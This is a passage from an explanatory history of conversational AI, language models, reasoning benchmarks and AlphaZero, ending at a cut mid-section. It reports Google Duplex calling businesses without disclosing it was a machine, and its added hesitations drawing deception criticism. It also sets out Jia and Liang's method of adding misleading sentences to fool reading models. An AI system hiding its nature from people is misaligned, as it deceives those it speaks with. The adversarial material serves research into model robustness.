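Judges also gave lower ratings than the public. More than a thousand Amazon employees volunteered to rate the socialbots in 2017, and their scores were 20% lower on average than those of ordinary users, although both groups ranked the socialbots in nearly the same order. Venkatesh, Khatri and colleagues (2018) report a similar gap in *On Evaluating and Comparing Open Domain Dialog Systems*, and suspect that people give lower scores when they are scrutinizing a conversation for interest. Users whom Amazon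 recruited to judge how engaging the conversations were gave an average rating of 2.4, compared with 3 from users in general.

Even the longer conversations were shallow. Those averaging four and a half minutes covered a mean of 8.4 topics, or about half a minute for each. Errors were also frequent. Shortly before the final, Amazon's analysts classed 11% of the 2017 finalists' replies as incorrect, irrelevant or inappropriate. At the finalists' usual pace of 11 turns in just under two minutes, a 20-minute conversation would have contained about a dozen such replies.

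Conversation length was an imperfect measure of quality. Some teams in 2017 added games and quizzes to get longer conversations and higher ratings. Amazon told the teams to remove these features and did not allow them in 2018.

*Advancing the State of the Art in Open Domain Dialog Systems* (Khatri, Pan and colleagues, 2018) reports that the goal in the second year was a 20-minute conversation with a rating of at least 4. The eight teams had better tools and a speech recognizer that made 30% fewer word errors than at the end of the 2017 contest. Live users rated all three finalists above a copy of Sounding Board with updated content. But in the judged final, the winner did slightly worse than Sounding Board had, though with a different panel. Neither year's winner lasted much more than half the required time. Amazon had expected the goal to take several years.

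An experiment by the Alana team suggests that the socialbots still depended on old methods. The team removed its bot's modules one at a time and measured the effect on ratings. Ratings fell most when it removed a set of rules based on ELIZA, a 1966 program that imitated a psychotherapist, a role that let it keep people talking with almost no knowledge of the world. Khatri and colleagues concluded that rules and retrieved sentences raised ratings because they were coherent, but coped poorly with the variety of things people say and often bored returning users.

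### Google Duplex

Google, by contrast, restricted the subject of conversation. At its developer conference in May 2018, chief executive Sundar Pichai played recordings of a program, Duplex, phoning a hair salon and a restaurant. In an exchange quoted by Scientific American, the program asked for noon, and the closest time the receptionist could offer was 1:15. The program then asked whether there was anything between ten and, "uh", twelve, and the receptionist found a slot at ten.

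Duplex could only book tables and haircuts or ask about holiday opening hours. Leviathan and Matias (2018) describe this restriction as one of their key insights in *Google Duplex*, the company's announcement, and write that the system "cannot carry out general conversations". The team trained a neural network on anonymized telephone calls. For each reply, the network used the speech recognizer's text, features of the sound, the conversation so far and details such as the service the customer wanted. The team separately trained the part that interpreted speech for each task, but drew on a shared collection of calls.

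A narrow subject makes ambiguous remarks much easier to interpret. In a restaurant booking, "OK for 4" can mean four o'clock or four people, and there are few other possible meanings. In open conversation, the same words could refer to almost anything. According to Pressman (2018), Scott Huffman, the engineering head of Google Assistant, told reporters that a lot could happen in a reservation call but also "not that many things".

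Duplex sounded human largely because of its timing. It inserted "um" and "uh" when it joined certain pieces of synthetic speech or needed more time to process a remark. People expect an instant answer to "hello?", so Duplex used faster, less reliable models for such remarks. Sometimes it did not wait for its main network and could respond within a tenth of a second, usually more hesitantly. Google found that a longer pause could sound more natural after a complicated sentence. These techniques made Duplex a more convincing caller but did not expand the range of subjects it could discuss.

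Some people suspected the recordings were fake. In June Google invited reporters to a hummus restaurant near its headquarters to answer Duplex's calls themselves. Gruber (2018) quotes their accounts, including one in which Huffman concedes that the original demonstration "maybe made it look a little too polished". The technology was real, but a few successful recordings could not show how often it worked.

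### The dispute over disclosure

The people who answered the calls in Pichai's recordings apparently did not know they were talking to a machine. The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci called this "horrifying" and objected especially to the added "um"s as a way to deceive the listener. *Google Should Have Thought About Duplex's Ethical Issues Before Showing It Off* (Meyer, 2018) argued that the company should have demonstrated safeguards along with the technology.

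Leviathan and Matias had written that transparency mattered, but promised only to experiment with the right approach. Within days of the demonstration, Google said it was designing Duplex "with disclosure built-in". BuzzFeed News' *Google Says Its Human-Sounding Robot Will Identify Itself On Phone Calls* reports that the company did not tell reporters how this would work. Popular Science's *This is what it’s like to speak with Google’s reservation-making AI service* reports that by the June tests, Duplex would introduce itself as an automated service and, in some cases, say that it was recording the call.

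A year later, a waiter in Albany, California, mistook a human caller for Google's automated assistant. A man with an Irish accent had telephoned to book a table, and the caller ID read "Google Assistant". The waiter was impressed and called the voice "perfectly human", but Google later confirmed that the caller was a person in a call center.

### How many calls people made

That call was one of several tests in The New York Times' *Google's Duplex Uses A.I. to Mimic Humans (Sometimes)* (2019). Google told the newspaper that people began about 25% of Duplex calls and stepped in during about 15% of the calls that the automated system began. Of every 100 calls, people began 25 and stepped in on about 11 of the other 75, so the software completed about 64 by itself.

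Google had always said that people were involved. In its 2018 announcement, it explained that Duplex could recognize a task it couldn't complete, such as an unusually complex appointment, and pass it to a human operator. But Pichai did not mention the operators in his demonstration.

The New York Times described Duplex as "still largely operated by humans", because people had made three of the newspaper's four successful bookings. If people began a random quarter of all calls, they would make at least three of four bookings only about 5% of the time. But two of the three calls went to the same restaurant, so the calls were not independent. Google said it might have used a person there because it had no clear sign that the restaurant took reservations. Four bookings are too few to refute Google's figures, which imply that software handled most calls.

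Google also had people make calls when it suspected that a user was a spammer, and said it was being cautious out of respect for businesses. Duplex might have completed some of the calls that people made, so the share it could have handled alone may have been higher than 64%.

In the one booking that the software made for the newspaper, the restaurant's manager kept asking for the date and the size of the party, and Duplex repeated them. When the manager then asked whether there would be any children, Duplex replied that it was booking for a client and wasn't sure. The manager was impressed, and the answer was sensible, but it would have suited almost any unexpected question about the guests. It is therefore weak evidence that Duplex could reason about a situation its developers had not foreseen.

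### Facebook M

Facebook's assistant M, a text service introduced in Messenger in August 2015, relied on people from the start. Facebook claimed that M could do more than other assistants because people supervised it, Quartz reported. The company originally planned for M to do everything from booking tickets to negotiating a lower utility bill. M once sent parrots to a news organization. It also provided pictures on request, which people drew, according to BuzzFeed News' *Facebook Is Shutting Down M, Its AI Concierge*.

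From the user's side, M came closer to general intelligence than any voice assistant. Users could ask for things that no developer had listed and often get them. But M could take on these new tasks because of its human contractors, who oversaw every request, according to Social Media Today, and worked around the clock for more than two years.

Facebook meant the contractors' work to train software that would gradually take over. Each request a person handled could serve as a training example. This works best when later requests resemble earlier ones, as requests for restaurant tables do. An order for parrots does much less to help the software handle the next user's electricity bill, so M's openness, which made it attractive, probably also made it hard to automate.

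M never reached more than about 2,000 people, all in California, and Facebook closed it on 19 January 2018. Facebook kept a feature called M suggestions. *Facebook is shutting down M, its personal assistant service* (2018) describes the feature as fully automated and lists its uses as suggesting payments, plans and stickers during Messenger chats. This list is the clearest indication of what Facebook trusted the software to do unsupervised after two and a half years. Contractors may have approved some replies drafted by the software, so the automated share of M's work was not necessarily as small as the list suggests.

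Facebook presented the closure of M as the end of an experiment. In a statement quoted in CNNMoney's *Facebook to shut down M, its personal assistant* (2018), the company said it had wanted to find out what people needed and expected of an assistant, and had "learned a lot". The statement does not mention cost, but the number of workers needed to expand the service would have been discouraging. If each request took a worker five minutes, a worker could handle 96 in an eight-hour shift. With each user making one request a day, 2,000 users would need about 21 workers a day, and a hundred million would need more than a million.

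### People who listened to recordings

Ordinary voice assistants also relied on human work, but users did not have to wait for it. People have to write or check many of the transcripts that train a speech recognizer. Ram and colleagues describe this work for the Alexa Prize. Amazon added hundreds of thousands of transcribed user remarks to the training data, and the recognizer's word error rate fell by nearly a third during the first contest. Trained analysts also read hundreds of thousands of exchanges and marked the bad replies.

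In 2019 news organizations reported that Amazon, Apple and Google had people listen to some recordings of everyday use of their assistants. Because a smart speaker could start recording by mistake, reviewers might hear conversations nobody had meant to record. The reports raised a serious privacy question but did not show that people were secretly answering requests. Reviewers worked on recordings after the assistant had responded. Their corrections could help the software recognize unfamiliar voices, but could not turn an assistant limited to a list of intents into one that accepted any request.

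### What the software could do alone

Without its contractors, M would have lost nearly everything that made it seem general. Duplex would still have handled its three tasks without human operators, but it would have completed them less often. To add another kind of call, Google needed experienced operators to monitor live calls and correct the system until it performed well enough. Each new task therefore depended partly on human labor, much as a new Alexa intent required a developer.

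The socialbots could talk about hundreds of subjects without a person on hand. But people had written the jokes, the facts and many of the rules in advance, so by Chollet's distinction between skill and the ability to acquire it, much of the socialbots' skill belonged to the writers. The socialbots could also cover so many subjects because mistakes matter less in chat than in practical tasks. A user who mentions Lois Lane and hears about the film's directors may not notice a mistake, but a restaurant booking for the wrong night is useless. M's users wanted things done, on any subject, and Facebook kept a person involved in every request.

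## Language models and tests of reasoning

While Amazon and Google added intents to their assistants one at a time, researchers gave language models a broad command of language by training them on billions of words of ordinary text, and only afterwards applied them to specific tasks. Alexa's speech recognizer already contained a language model, which estimated whether "fifteen" or "fifty" was more likely. The research models of 2018 and 2019 made the same kind of estimate, but they were much larger and could also answer questions about a passage, work out what a pronoun referred to and write plausible news stories.

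### Predicting the missing word

Researchers call this first stage pretraining. It works roughly like this:

1. Software splits the text into tokens, which are common words and pieces of rarer ones, and represents each token by a list of numbers.
2. The neural network receives a stretch of text with a token missing, often the next one, and calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary.
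3. The software adjusts the weights as in any other training, here to make the token that really stood there more probable.
4. It repeats this over the whole text collection, often several times.

The error that training reduces is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the right token. Suppose the text is "She put the milk back in the" and the network gives "fridge" a probability of 0.20. The error is −ln 0.20, or 1.61. If the adjustment raises the probability to 0.25, the error falls to 1.39. For a model that reads from left to right, training tries to minimize the sum of these errors:

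L = −Σ ln P(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁)

- wₜ is the token at position t in the text.
- P(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁) is the probability that the network gives to that token after processing all the earlier ones.
- Σ is an instruction to add up the terms for every position.

A language model is trained to predict the next word in a text, so nobody has to label the right answers. The developer of an Alexa skill typically provided a few hundred sample phrases, whereas a language model could learn from any text its developers could download. Good predictions also require more than grammar. Completing "The capital of Peru is" requires a fact, and knowing who committed the crime would help in completing the last page of a detective story. A network might acquire that kind of knowledge or only learn word patterns that usually go along with it, and its predictions alone don't show which.

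The leading models used a network design called the transformer, which Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues at Google introduced in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). A transformer represents each token as a list of numbers. It calculates how relevant every other available token is, then mixes in their numbers, weighted by relevance. In "the bank raised its interest rates", the word "interest" can shift the numbers for "bank" toward its financial meaning. Transformers process all the positions in a training text at once, which made it practical to train them on very large collections of text.

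### BERT and fine-tuning

The larger version of Google's BERT (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) had 340 million weights. It was trained on about 3.3 billion words, roughly three-quarters from Wikipedia and the rest from books. The training software picked 15% of the tokens at random, hid most of them, and trained the network to recover them from the words on both sides, rather than to predict the next word. It also trained the network to judge whether one sentence had really followed another in the source.

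The second stage, fine-tuning, adapts the network to a particular job. Devlin and colleagues added a small new output layer and continued training on labeled examples, adjusting all the weights, old and new. For tests whose answers are phrases from a passage, the new layer gave each word one score for starting the answer and another for ending it. To choose an intent, the layer could score each possible intent. Chen and colleagues' version of BERT, which recognized the title of the Polish film, worked in much this way. Fine-tuning took an hour or less on one of Google's cloud processors. BERT set records on eleven language tasks.

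This was transfer on a larger scale than Amazon's engineers had achieved with their 14% cut in errors. Learning to fill in missing words in Wikipedia articles helped the network judge film reviews and answer questions. But each fine-tuned copy did only one job and usually needed thousands of labeled examples to learn it, so it was still narrow AI by the usual definition.

Google began using BERT in its search engine in October 2019, a year after publishing it, and Amazon only started to replace the simple models behind Alexa skills in 2020. The assistants on sale were therefore a year or two behind the research. Part of the delay arose because assistants had to answer millions of requests, each within a fraction of a second, and a network with hundreds of millions of weights was expensive to run.

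### GPT-2 and tasks without training

OpenAI's GPT-2, from February 2019, did not use fine-tuning. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) trained a transformer with 1.5 billion weights to predict the next token in 8 million web pages. They chose pages linked to in upvoted Reddit posts as a simple way to filter out junk.

Radford and colleagues reasoned that web text already contains examples of many tasks, such as articles with summaries and French phrases followed by translations. A model that predicts such text well must therefore be able to do the tasks to some extent. They had GPT-2 attempt both tasks without changing its weights. For a summary, they gave it an article followed by "TL;DR:" ("too long; didn't read"), which people online write before a short version of a long post. For a translation, they gave it some pairs of English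 and French sentences joined by equals signs, then a new sentence and an equals sign.

GPT-2 set records on seven of eight tests of word prediction. In a test of questions about a passage, it did as well as three of four older systems that had learned from more than 127,000 labeled examples. But its summaries scored barely better than three sentences picked at random from the article, and often confused details such as how many cars were in a crash. GPT-2 translated into French slightly worse than a program that replaced each word using a dictionary. It answered 4.1% of factual questions correctly when it had no passage to consult.

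GPT-2's free writing was more impressive. Given an opening about scientists finding unicorns in the Andes, it wrote the rest of a news story, which OpenAI published. The continuation had quotations, a named researcher and a sensible structure, but it gave the unicorns four horns. OpenAI disclosed that this was the best of ten attempts and that the model sometimes wrote about fires burning under water. These errors give a better idea of what the model could do than OpenAI's widely reported decision to hold back the full version at first.

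### Pronouns, passages and inferences

Researchers had several benchmarks meant to require understanding. "The Winograd Schema Challenge" (Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern, 2012) proposed one as an alternative to Turing's test. A typical item is "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big." The system must say what is too big. Replacing "big" with "small" changes the answer from the trophy to the suitcase, so grammar alone is not enough to answer correctly. Cognilytica's question about Paul trying to call George comes from the same collection of Winograd schemas.

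In one study, people got about 92% of Winograd schema pronoun questions right. The best program in a 2016 contest got 58% on a set of similar questions. GPT-2 reached 70.7% without training on the task. The testers replaced the pronoun with each candidate and checked which version of the sentence GPT-2 gave a higher probability. By the end of 2019, a system had reached 90.1%. Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019) built it by fine-tuning RoBERTa, Facebook's more thoroughly trained version of BERT, on tens of thousands of new pronoun problems that they collected for *WinoGrande*.

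Sakaguchi and colleagues questioned that score because some of the old items can be answered from word associations. In a sentence about lions eating zebras because "they" are predators, the word "predators" occurs near "lions" more often than near "zebras". After an algorithm filtered out new problems with clues like this, the best model scored 79% and people scored 94%.

The Stanford Question Answering Dataset (SQuAD) tests reading. Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) paid people online to write more than 100,000 questions about paragraphs from Wikipedia, each with an answer that appears word for word in the paragraph. For example, one paragraph explains that precipitation is condensed water vapor that "falls under gravity". The question is what causes precipitation to fall, and the answer is "gravity".

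The main SQuAD score, F1, gives partial credit. It combines the share of the system's words that are in the correct answer (P) with the share of the correct answer's words that the system found (R):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

A system that replied "under gravity" would have P = 0.5 and R = 1, for an F1 of 0.67. People scored 91.2 on average, and lost many of their points over where a phrase should begin and end rather than by misreading. BERT scored 93.2 in October 2018 because it had learned very precisely which phrases the question writers tended to mark, so its higher score didn't mean that it read better than people.

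Wang, Singh and colleagues released GLUE in April 2018. It combined nine tasks into one score, so that a system could not succeed by being good at only one. In several tasks, the system reads a text and decides whether a statement follows from it. One text reports that Dana Reeve, the widow of the actor Christopher Reeve, has died of lung cancer. The statement is "Christopher Reeve had an accident." He did have one, but this doesn't follow from the text, so the right answer is no. By the middle of 2019, several systems had scored above the human average on GLUE.

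Most of the researchers who made GLUE replaced it in May 2019 with SuperGLUE, which has eight harder tasks. In one task, a model reads "My body cast a shadow over the grass" and chooses the more likely cause, either that the sun was rising or that the grass was cut. In October, Google's T5, a transformer with 11 billion weights, came within a point of the human score on SuperGLUE.

| Benchmark | People | Early system | Best by the end of 2019 |
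|---|---|---|---|
| Winograd schemas (accuracy) | 92% | 58% (2016) | 90% |
| SQuAD, first version (F1) | 91.2 | 51 (2016) | 95 |
| GLUE (average score) | 87.1 | 70 (2018) | about 90 |
| SuperGLUE (average score) | 89.8 | 71.5 (May 2019) | 88.9 |

The people whose scores make up the human average on GLUE had read brief instructions and practiced on about 20 examples of each task, while the models had often trained on thousands. The two sets of scores are hardly comparable by Chollet's measure, which takes into account how much experience a system needs to acquire a skill.

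### Sentences that misled the models

While these scores were rising, other researchers checked how the models got their answers. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, added one irrelevant sentence to the end of each SQuAD paragraph. One paragraph says that John Elway led his team to victory in Super Bowl XXXIII at age 38, and the question asks for the quarterback who was 38 in that game. Jia and Liang built the extra sentence in four steps:

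1. They changed names, numbers and some other words in the question, so that it asked about someone who was 37 in "Champ Bowl XXXIV".
2. They invented an answer of the right type, Jeff Dean.
3. A program turned the altered question and the invented answer into a statement.
4. People recruited online corrected the grammar.

Jia and Liang added the sentence "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV" to a paragraph. The sentence contradicts nothing in the paragraph and does not answer the question, but one of the leading models changed its answer from John Elway to Jeff Dean. Across sixteen published models, added sentences like this one lowered the average F1 from 75 to 36. When Jia and Liang allowed ungrammatical strings of words, the average for four of the models fell to 7.

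The models had evidently learned to look for a phrase of the right type surrounded by words like those in the question. This method works well on SQuAD, where every question has an answer in the paragraph and there is rarely more than one plausible candidate.

*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) looked for similar habits in models that classify whether one sentence follows from another. McCoy and colleagues suspected that the models labeled the second sentence as following from the first just because it reused the same words. They used templates to generate 30,000 sentence pairs, known as HANS, in which every word of the second sentence appears in the first, but the second follows from the first only half the time. For instance, "The doctor was paid by the actor" doesn't imply "The doctor paid the actor", and "The doctor near the actor danced" doesn't imply "The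 actor danced".

BERT, fine-tuned on a standard collection of such judgments, got 84% right on that collection's own test. On HANS it was nearly perfect when the answer was yes, but when the answer was no, it was right less than a fifth of the time for each of the three kinds of overlap that McCoy and colleagues tried, which is far worse than chance. The training data helps explain this. In its examples with complete word overlap, the statement followed about eight times as often as it didn't, so "yes" was usually the right guess.

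In *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, Niven and Kao (2019) found that BERT used an even cruder shortcut on a test of choosing the unstated assumption behind an argument. BERT scored 77%, three points below untrained people, but much of that score came from the presence of words such as "not" in the right answers. After Niven and Kao added reworded items so that these words no longer gave away the answer, BERT's score fell to about chance.

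### Whether shortcuts disqualify a system

People take shortcuts too. Erickson and Mattson (1981), in *From Words to Meaning*, asked people how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. Most answered "two", although they knew that it was Noah. Ferreira (2003) found in *The Misinterpretation of Noncanonical Sentences* that people sometimes mistake who did what in a sentence like "The dog was bitten by the man", which is close to the error BERT made about the doctor and the actor. If these lapses don't show that people cannot understand language, a model's lapses don't prove that the model cannot.

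But the comparison has limits. Jia and Liang also tested their misleading sentences on people. Adding one sentence, chosen at random, lowered people's F1 from 92.6 to 89.2, while the main models they tested lost about 30 points. A person who gets the Moses question wrong also sees the mistake as soon as somebody points it out, whereas BERT had no comparable way to correct itself.

Another reply, which is largely correct, is that later models overcame these weaknesses. Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018) produced a second version of SQuAD with more than 50,000 questions that look answerable but aren't, which penalizes a system for choosing the nearest plausible phrase. A strong model that had scored 86 on the first version scored 66 on the second. By the fall of 2019, the best systems scored about 92, above the human score of 89.5. Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on Robustness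 to Spurious Correlations Using Pre-trained Language Models*, found that larger models with more pretraining also did better on HANS, because they could learn from the few training examples that contradicted the shortcut.

Training a model to handle one kind of misleading text did not always prepare it for a slightly different kind, though. When Jia and Liang trained a model on their misleading sentences, its score on such paragraphs rose from 35 to 70. They then put the extra sentence at the beginning instead of the end and drew the invented answers from a different list, and the score fell back to 39, because the model had learned to ignore the last sentence. The evidence in 2019 therefore favored a middle view: the models had gained a great deal of real, reusable knowledge of language, but a high benchmark score was a poor guide to how they would do on items from a different source.

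### A puzzle with three examples

All these tests came with large training sets, or with plenty of related text on the web. In November 2019 Chollet published the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), later renamed ARC-AGI, which he designed so that neither would help. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2024) describe the format in *ARC Prize 2024*. Each task shows at least two pairs of colored grids, and typically three. In each pair, the same unstated rule turns the input grid into the output grid. The solver gets a new input grid and has two attempts to draw the output exactly, choosing the size of the grid and the color of every cell. Grids can be up to 30 by 30 cells, with ten possible colors.

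Every task has a different rule. The rules draw only on what Chollet calls core knowledge, which children have by about the age of four: that objects persist, that shapes can contain or touch each other, and how to count a few things. No task requires language or facts.

Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, describe one of the easiest. The grids are three cells by three, and each row of the input has one gray cell. In the output, each row is a single color. Two of the examples and the test look like this:

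| Row | First example | Second example | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | Gray on the right → green | Gray on the left → red | Gray on the right → ? |
| Middle | Gray in the center → yellow | Gray in the center → yellow | Gray on the left → ? |
| Bottom | Gray on the left → red | Gray on the left → red | Gray in the center → ? |

The first example alone fits at least two rules. The color might depend on the row, with green always at the top, or on the position of the gray cell. In the second example the top row is red, which rules out the first rule. The position of the gray cell explains all six rows, so the answer to the test is green, red, yellow. A solver has to think of a rule, notice what would refute it and try another, using only a few examples.

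Other tasks need more steps. In one example from *Exploring Human Behavior During Abstract Rule Inference and Problem Solving* (Ahn, Do and colleagues, 2026), any group of fewer than three touching cells of the same color turns green. Ahn and colleagues gave 75 of the easier, public tasks to 260 people aged 18 to 35, with up to three attempts at each. The 40 people supervised by video solved about 90%, and the 220 who worked alone online about 80%. People started drawing sooner as the session went on but became slightly less accurate, which suggests that they were working out each rule afresh rather than improving with practice.

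The human scores on the harder, secret tasks that decide contests come from only two people, who scored 97% and 98%. Chollet and colleagues also cite a larger study in which ten people attempted each of the hard public tasks, and 99% of those tasks were solved by at least one person.

### The 2020 contest

The first contest ran in 2020 on Kaggle, a website for machine learning competitions. It had a $20,000 prize fund and attracted 913 teams, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The winning entry solved about 20% of the secret tasks by brute-force search, without a neural network. Its author had written a library of operations on grids, such as cutting out a shape or changing a color. The program tried these operations together, kept any combination that turned every example input into its output, and applied it to the test input.

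Such a search soon becomes impractical. With 100 operations, there are 100 million sequences of four steps and a trillion of six. A person solving the gray-cell puzzle considers only the few rules that seem promising.

Neural networks did far worse. Chollet and colleagues report that no entry based on deep learning, which trains networks with many layers, scored above 1%. OpenAI's GPT-3 came out that year and was more than 100 times the size of GPT-2. It scored zero on the public tasks when testers simply gave it the puzzles as text.

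The contest also exposed a weakness of ARC. The 2020 entries together solved 49% of the secret tasks, so about half the tasks were open to some form of brute force, and a program could have scored 49% without anything like general intelligence. The winning program's library of operations was useful because its author understood the puzzles, much as an Alexa skill depended on a developer to list its intents. But the program could combine its operations in ways its author had not planned, which Alexa could not do with its skills.

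### From 20% to saturation

After four years of slow progress, the best score on the secret tasks was only 33% in 2023. It jumped to 55.5% in the 2024 contest, mainly through test-time training, in which a language model briefly retrains on the examples in each puzzle before answering. Another entrant, Ryan Greenblatt, had OpenAI's GPT-4o write thousands of short programs for each puzzle and kept those that reproduced the examples. This method scored 42% on a separate leaderboard that allowed more computing power.

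At the end of 2024, OpenAI's o3 did well on the ARC puzzles without a custom program for them. It was a reasoning model, a new type that writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before answering. By 2026, Beger and colleagues considered the first version of ARC nearly saturated.

The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, released two successors. ARC-AGI-2 (March 2025) keeps the grids but uses rules with more steps, so a task takes a person about five minutes instead of 30 seconds. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that at least two members of the public solved each task, out of the two to ten who tried it. ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026) replaces the puzzles with small games. The player sees a grid and a few controls but gets no instructions, and has to find out by experiment what the controls do and what counts as winning. The score depends on how many moves the player needs compared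 with people.

| Version | People | AI at first | AI in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | 97% and 98% (two testers) | 20% (2020 contest) | Nearly saturated |
| ARC-AGI-2 (2025) | All tasks solvable | 24% (2025 contest) | 91.25% (2026 contest) |
| ARC-AGI-3 (2026) | All games solvable | Below 1% (March 2026) | 81.2% or 100%, depending on setup |

Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) covers the latest results, published on 4 December. Four teams passed 85% on the secret ARC-AGI-2 tasks, the threshold that *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) had set for the grand prize. Contest programs must run on modest hardware without internet access. Yi-Chia Chen had the best score, and EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) calls the award the first ARC-AGI grand prize.

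The two figures for ARC-AGI-3 reflect a dispute about memory. Under the foundation's standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributed its model's low score largely to this, and showed that the score tripled when the model kept its earlier reasoning and condensed long histories. The foundation now reports both kinds of result. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gave that model 62.7% under the standard setup and 99.9% with its reasoning preserved. It needed fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels. By December, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 100% with its reasoning preserved, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the best standard score, 81.2%. The standard setup is useful for comparing companies' models, but the higher figure seems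 fairer for comparing models with people, who remember what they were thinking a move ago.

The ARC Prize Foundation itself has doubts about whether scores on the first two versions reflect the ability that Chollet set out to measure. A developer can have a model invent millions of similar puzzles and train on the solutions, until the secret tasks are no longer new. In one check, Google's Gemini 3 correctly used ARC's private numbering of colors, in which 3 is green and 6 is magenta, although the testers had not mentioned ARC or the numbering. Training on similar puzzles explains scores on ARC-AGI-3 less well, because the foundation rejected games that were too alike, which it judged partly by whether one short program could solve both.

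Beger and colleagues tested whether a model that solves a puzzle can use the rule in other ways, such as writing it as a program, spotting examples that break it, or working backward from output to input. Three leading models of early 2026 solved 84% to 89% of the public training puzzles, but the five models tested also passed all five extra tests on only 21% to 58% of the puzzles. Some of that drop comes from requiring five passes at once, since a model that passed each test independently 85% of the time would pass all five only 44% of the time. But the models also often contradicted a rule they had stated correctly, and on 50 new puzzles they passed all five tests only 1% to 8% of the time. HANS revealed the same kind of gap in BERT. The gap may have narrowed since the study, which mostly gave the models little time to reason, because newer models have appeared.

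### How close the models of 2019 were

GPT-2 could attempt tasks that no assistant on sale could. If asked to compare two horoscopes, for example, it would have written some kind of answer, even though nobody at OpenAI had prepared it for that question. The answer might well have been irrelevant, and GPT-2 could not have set a timer or turned on a light. On Chollet's scale, its ability to attempt unforeseen tasks was a first, unreliable step from local toward broad generalization.

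Language models of the late 2010s were a long way from general reasoning. The best systems of 2019 came close to human scores on SuperGLUE after training on thousands of examples. But neural networks given only three examples of an unfamiliar rule solved almost nothing, even a year later, when they were 100 times larger. Most of the apparent closeness to human performance therefore came from the training data.

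There were nonetheless some signs of what came next. Radford and colleagues had trained GPT-2 in four sizes. Performance on most tasks rose with size, and even the largest model could have learned more from its training text. Researchers would long argue about how far scaling could go. Systems had also begun to overtake human scores on benchmarks quickly. They passed the human score on GLUE a little over a year after its release, and on SuperGLUE in January 2021. When Chollet released ARC, he suggested using a neural network to guide a search through possible programs. The best contest entries of 2026 work on a related principle. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one in which copies of a language model write programs, test them on the examples and revise them. For the ARC-AGI-3 games, the copies keep files of confirmed rules and rejected guesses.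 The entry scored 87.22 on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2 and 75.56 on the one for ARC-AGI-3.

Reasoning models were much harder to foresee. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, researchers discovered only in 2022 that language models do better when they write out intermediate steps, and in March 2026 the newest models still did poorly on the 2019 puzzles if they had to answer without such steps. Someone who correctly predicted in 2019 how much language models would grow could still have expected them to fail at the gray-cell puzzle.

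## Game-playing systems and the transfer of skill

BERT and GPT-2 learned from text that people had written, but AlphaZero, which DeepMind presented in December 2017, reached superhuman strength at chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) without studying any human games. AlphaZero and similar programs for video games were the period's strongest evidence that one method of learning could work on many problems. However, DeepMind trained a separate AlphaZero player for each game, so no single player knew all three.

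### How AlphaZero learned

A conventional chess program such as Stockfish examines tens of millions of positions a second. It scores each one with a formula that people have designed and tuned, which covers such things as the value of the pieces and the safety of the king. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, used neural networks instead, but its training began with records of human games. AlphaZero started with only the rules and a network with random weights. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe how it improved:

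1. The network receives a position. It gives each possible move a probability, which serves as a first guess at the best move, and estimates the result as a number from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win).
2. A tree search looks ahead from that position by simulating 800 lines of play. It favors moves that the network rates highly, that have led to good positions so far, or that it has rarely tried.
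3. The program works out what share of the simulations began with each move, and picks its move at random in proportion to those shares.
4. It plays both sides in this way until the game ends, then labels every position with the final result for the player to move: 1, 0 or −1.
5. Training adjusts the network to bring its probabilities closer to the search's shares and its estimate closer to the final result. The adjusted network plays the next games.

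The error that training reduces is:

l = (z − v)² − Σ πₐ ln pₐ + c‖θ‖²

- z is the final result and v is the network's estimate of it.
- πₐ is the search's share for move a, and pₐ is the probability that the network gave that move.
- c‖θ‖² is a small penalty that keeps the weights, θ, from growing too large.

Suppose the network gives three moves probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and estimates the result at 0.1. The search runs 200, 560 and 40 simulations on them, or shares of 0.25, 0.70 and 0.05, and the player goes on to win. The first term is then 0.81 and the second 1.10. If training changes the probabilities to 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1 and the estimate to 0.3, the terms fall to 0.49 and 0.83.

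AlphaZero could improve without human examples because looking ahead usually finds better moves than the network's first guess. The network learns to predict the moves this search finds, so the next search starts from better guesses and finds even better moves.

Silver and colleagues played 100 games against a leading program in each game, with a minute for each move.

| Game | Opponent | Won | Drawn | Lost | Training games | Training time |
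|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Stockfish | 28 | 72 | 0 | 44 million | 9 hours |
| Shogi | Elmo | 90 | 2 | 8 | 24 million | 12 hours |
| Go | AlphaGo Zero (trained for 3 days) | 60 | – | 40 | 21 million | 34 hours |

Chess programmers objected that the fixed minute per move and a small memory allowance had handicapped Stockfish. DeepMind responded with a longer match, reported in the version of its paper that *Science* published in December 2018. AlphaZero won 155 of the 1,000 games, lost 6 and drew the rest. AlphaZero also searched far more selectively, examining about 80,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million.

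The training times are short only because DeepMind used 5,000 of Google's specialized chips to generate the games. On one chip, generating the chess games would have taken about five years.

### One algorithm, three players

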